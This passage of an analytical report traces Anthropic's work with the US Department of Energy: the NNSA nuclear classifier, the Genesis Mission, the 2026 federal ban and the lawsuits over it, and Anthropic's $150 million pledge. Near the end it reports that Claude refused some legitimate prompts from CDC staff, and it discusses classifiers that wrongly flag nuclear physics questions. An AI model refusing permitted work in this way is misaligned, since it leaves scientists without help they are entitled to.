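Anthropic credits NNSA and DOE's national laboratories with helping to build the classifier but does not name the laboratories. Livermore, which was adopting Claude at about the same time, may have been one of them, but this is speculation. The expertise overlaps, because the people best able to recognise a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons work in the same system as those who want useful answers about nuclear physics.

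Scientific use could help the testing most by supplying realistic benign conversations, which the 2025 test lacked. Records like those from the AI Jam and Oak Ridge's nuclear energy event show how experts talk, including the odd phrasing and half-finished thoughts that synthetic prompts tend to leave out. Anthropic has not said that it used any of these records for the classifier. The Jam records would also be biased, because the reviews would tend to remove borderline conversations, which are the most useful for training a classifier.

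Testing can help science in return. A research director may be more willing to give thousands of staff access to Claude if the government's nuclear specialists have already examined it. A classifier that reliably allows questions about reactor physics would also let Anthropic avoid blunter measures, such as refusing whole topics. But if it often flagged legitimate work, scientists would avoid asking nuclear questions or take them to another company's model.

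DOE helps to judge whether Claude is dangerous, and it might be too lenient because it benefits if its scientists have a capable model with few restrictions. NNSA also supplied the indicators for the classifier and checked the classifier's labels, so no separate body reviewed the work. But NNSA has a strong reason to be strict, because it would bear much of the blame if an AI system helped someone obtain a nuclear weapon. It is also semi-autonomous, which gives it some distance from the laboratories that mostly do open science. The weapons laboratories do not need a lenient public classifier, since people with clearances can use separate systems.

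There is no public evidence that the department's interest in using Claude has softened its tests. DOE helped to build the classifier and its laboratories use Claude, which probably makes the classifier better designed but its results harder to trust. DOE has more reason to limit false positives than an agency concerned only with security, because they would hinder thousands of its own scientists. But it is not an independent judge of either the classifier or Claude. A reviewer with the right clearances and no stake in Claude could examine the indicators, the missed conversations and the full results of the red-teaming. Neither Anthropic nor DOE has announced such a review.

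The more practical weakness is that testing the models and using them in the laboratories both depend on the relationship between Anthropic and the government. NNSA needs Anthropic's cooperation to test new models in classified settings, and the laboratories need the government's permission to use them. A political dispute over one can therefore interrupt the other, and the president's order of February 2026 put both in doubt.

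## The Genesis Mission, the 2026 federal ban and the renewed commitment

On 24 November 2025, three months before that order, Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. DOE leads it through Darío Gil, its under secretary for science. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Clare Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the mission's executive order calls for a shared platform where specialised models would be trained on federal scientific data and AI agents would test hypotheses and automate parts of the research.

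Genesis covers weapons as well as open science. Its three themes are energy, discovery science and national security, and in July 2026 NNSA and the Pentagon took on the task of shortening weapons design time, GovConWire reported. A company that joins Genesis need not contribute to both weapons work and open science.

### What Anthropic and DOE agreed in December 2025

Anthropic and 23 other organisations joined the Genesis Mission in December 2025, all signing memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy (DOE). *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* explains that each had expressed interest in response to a DOE request for information or already had relevant projects with the department. The full list in insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia, so Anthropic had no exclusive position.

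Anthropic called the arrangement a multi-year partnership, but most of its announcement describes intentions. The company "seeks to provide" DOE researchers with Claude and a team of its engineers, "aspires to expand" its existing work with the department, and refers to "potential future arrangements" as the next stage. The announcement gives no budget, number of users or start date. The only past projects Anthropic names in it are the nuclear classifier and the Livermore deployment, which both predate Genesis. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties hope to do without obliging anyone to pay or deliver, so the December agreement probably contained few firm commitments.

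Under the plans, Anthropic's engineers would build agents for DOE's most pressing problems, "Skills" that give Claude specialised knowledge of a scientific workflow, and Model Context Protocol servers. The protocol is an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI models to other software. A server is a program that connects the model to a database or an instrument and gives it a list of available actions, such as reading a detector or starting a scan. Claude chooses an action and fills in the settings, then the server passes the request on and returns the result, which Claude can use to decide what to do next.

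This would be a big change from the AI Jam, where scientists typed in problems and judged the answers. If Claude can operate an instrument, a mistake may ruin a sample or waste scarce instrument time. The laboratory would have to decide which actions to make available to Claude and which of those a person must approve.

Anthropic named three areas of research. In energy, it suggested that Claude could speed up permit reviews and help scientists working on advanced nuclear technology. In biology, it proposed early-warning systems for pandemics, detection of biological threats and faster drug development. For scientific productivity, it proposed using fifty years of DOE research to suggest new ideas and find patterns that people missed. The announcement states that Claude "has the capacity" to access this research, which does not mean that DOE has provided it.

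### The quarrel with the Pentagon

By the time of the December announcement, Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude under a proposed new deployment on its GenAI.mil platform. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

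Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given how serious a mistake could be. It also feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might gather more information about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it preferred.

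According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon said it had no interest in either use and would act only within the law, but it insisted on access without limits. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon argued that a vendor restricting lawful use of a critical capability would "insert itself into the chain of command" and endanger troops. Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

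One of the disputed cases was nuclear. Sarah Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, citing the Washington Post, that the two sides debated whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile launched at the United States. This case is hard for Anthropic's position because a defender has only minutes to act and would be tempted to leave people out of the decision.

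On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

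The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to do any business with Anthropic. Two letters dated 3 March made the designation formal under two laws, which later led to two court cases.

### DOE under the president's order

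The order also applied to DOE, which had no part in the dispute. Claude was then available across Livermore and at Berkeley Lab, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Idaho National Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear energy, was piloting it for coding and other tasks, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The article drew on federal inventories of AI use and doesn't give the pilot's size or results.

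It was unclear how quickly DOE had to stop using Anthropic's products. After demanding an immediate halt, Trump allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War" that used the products "at various levels". FedScoop took this to cover any agency already using Claude, while PBS reported that the Pentagon had six months and most agencies had to stop at once.

Some departments acted immediately. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff it was disabling Claude, and the State Department said it was taking steps to comply. DOE was more cautious. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem's publication, the Exchange Monitor, that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement does not mention any cancelled contract or withdrawn access.

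Hegseth's directive could also have affected the laboratories through the contractors that run them. Sandia's operator, for example, is a subsidiary of Honeywell, which sells to the military. Read literally, the directive would have required such a company to cut its ties with Anthropic whatever DOE's review concluded.

The order suited NNSA's tests of Claude even less. If testing counted as "use", the government would have stopped checking a model that was still on sale to everyone else. There was a good case for exempting the tests, but neither Trump's post nor NNSA's statement contained an exemption.

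It is unclear whether the testing stopped. NNSA's review covered all uses of Anthropic's technology, presumably including the tests, but its outcome is not public. Anthropic's risk reports have no nuclear section. The best sign that security work continued is the August judgment in Anthropic's lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government was "even now" discussing collaboration on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in a range of sensitive contexts. She did not specifically mention nuclear testing there.

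### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists DOE, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, among the defendants. Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its public statements without first giving it a chance to respond.

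On 26 March Judge Lin blocked the president's order while the case continued. Her injunction covered 17 named agencies, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. DOE was almost certainly one of them, since it was a defendant and posted the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) on its website. The injunction barred agencies from enforcing the ban or telling their contractors to follow it. It did not require anyone to use Claude, and the judge delayed it for seven days so the government could appeal.

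On 6 April the government reported that agencies had restored access to Anthropic's products and directed contractors to reinstate them, according to Mondaq. If this was true throughout DOE, any interruption at Livermore lasted at most about five and a half weeks. Mondaq's summary does not mention Livermore specifically, and it is unclear whether the laboratory's staff ever lost access to Claude. The laboratory and Anthropic were in contact by July, when a company representative joined the industry panel at the laboratory's training clinic.

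In her final judgment on 27 August, six months after Trump's order, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and broken the law on supply-chain designations. She set aside the designation before her, the ban on contractors' dealings with the company, and the steps agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. Some agencies won on certain claims because they had taken either no relevant action or only interim measures.

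The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside national security systems, but the government backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic's hostility in the press made it untrustworthy. But the Pentagon's own security agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the disputed restrictions were in force.

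The government's lawyers also pointed repeatedly to an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 its staff were using a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem, and the judge found no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious or was unhappy with the solution. The incident does little to support a claim of sabotage, but it is good evidence that safeguards built for the public can obstruct government scientists with legitimate questions. The national laboratories could face the same problem, since Livermore's Claude for Enterprise is also a commercial product.

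Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that Hegseth had acted reasonably in finding Claude a supply-chain risk and had not violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The law firm A&O Shearman explains that this case concerned only the designation under the second law, and that the president's order was part of the California case. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bind the California court, and an appeal there was still open in October.

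DOE has therefore been free to use Claude for its own work since the August judgment, though the appeal could change that. But A&O Shearman warned after the March injunction that government contractors still had obligations under the second designation, and the September ruling left that designation in place. The weapons laboratories may therefore have to keep Claude out of some of their military projects while using it freely elsewhere.

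### The October 2026 commitment

While the lawsuits continued, Genesis grew well beyond DOE. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported more than 15 participating agencies. That month DOE announced the first 278 Genesis research projects, 87 of them led by national laboratories and 168 by universities. By October the first-year total had reached 297, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

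Although the government had vowed in February never to do business with Anthropic again, the White House announced on 8 October that the company was among the technology companies making new contributions to a presidential programme. The announcement came thirteen days after the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the designations. Anthropic pledged $150 million over three years, for more than 15 agencies and several hundred projects.

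Eleven companies pledged a total of $2.4 billion, according to Lindsey Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic's share is about 6% of the total and three quarters of OpenAI's. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) had announced more than $800 million from partners, and it is unclear whether the October total includes that sum.

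The $2.4 billion consists of AI tools and compute credits, although Wilkinson writes of companies "putting more money" into Genesis. A credit lets a researcher use a company's product up to a stated value. Researchers cannot use it to pay a salary or buy a microscope, and a project gets no value from credits it never uses. A credit also costs the company less than its face value if the company sets its prices above its running costs. Most or all of Anthropic's $150 million is probably not cash, but the split between model access, engineers' time and anything else is not public.

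$150 million spread evenly over 297 projects would come to about $505,000 each, or $168,000 a year, which could pay for heavy use of Claude by a small research team. Use will be uneven, because some projects will prefer another company's model and others will hardly need a language model. The credits may also benefit Anthropic commercially, since a laboratory that builds its agents and instrument connections around Claude has a reason to keep paying for it after the credits run out.

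The pledge is more definite than the December 2025 announcement because it specifies an amount and a period. But it is still a promise of supply, and there is little evidence of what scientists have done with Claude under Genesis. DOE's tally of projects does not show how many use Claude, and neither DOE nor Anthropic appears to have published a finished scientific result from a national laboratory that depended on it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has a more concrete result: it announced in January 2026 that it had completed its first AI-planned drive on Mars with Claude's help, Axios reported.

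Neither side appears to have announced new NNSA evaluations or an updated nuclear classifier as part of the October pledge, so the scientific work has recovered more visibly than the security work, though this may reflect secrecy. The Pentagon also has a place in Genesis, and it is unclear whether its projects, or the joint work with NNSA on weapons design, could use Anthropic's credits while one designation stands.

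### Does Genesis take money from other research?

The executive order that created Genesis committed no funding. By spring 2026 DOE had awarded $320 million, mainly for the platform, and had invited research teams to apply for a further $293 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that most of this money came from DOE's regular annual budget, including efforts its Office of Science had previously funded, or from money laboratories can spend on research they choose. A 2025 spending law supplied some of the rest, with $150 million for civilian AI work and $115 million for NNSA.

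Critics fear that this will hurt other fields. The Office of Science supports research from biofuels to particle physics, and observers told the journalist Adrian Cho that it could shrink until it held only the work that did not fit the new priorities. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one said anonymously. Yuqing Liu reported in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (April 2026) that agencies leading the AI effort faced significant budget cuts. In a November interview with Zhang, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

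Part of the disagreement is over what counts as diversion. If a physics group that already had DOE money now receives it for an AI project under Genesis, the money has stayed in science, but the physicists may have less choice over what to study. The sums are modest so far. If all $613 million had come from one year of the Office of Science's $8.2 billion budget, it would be about 7.5%, and the true share is lower because other sources contributed. A cut of that size would still harm research if it fell on a few small fields.

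Company contributions only partly ease the pressure. They can save DOE money on AI services it would otherwise have bought, but a laboratory that loses funding for a technician or a beamline cannot replace either with Claude credits.
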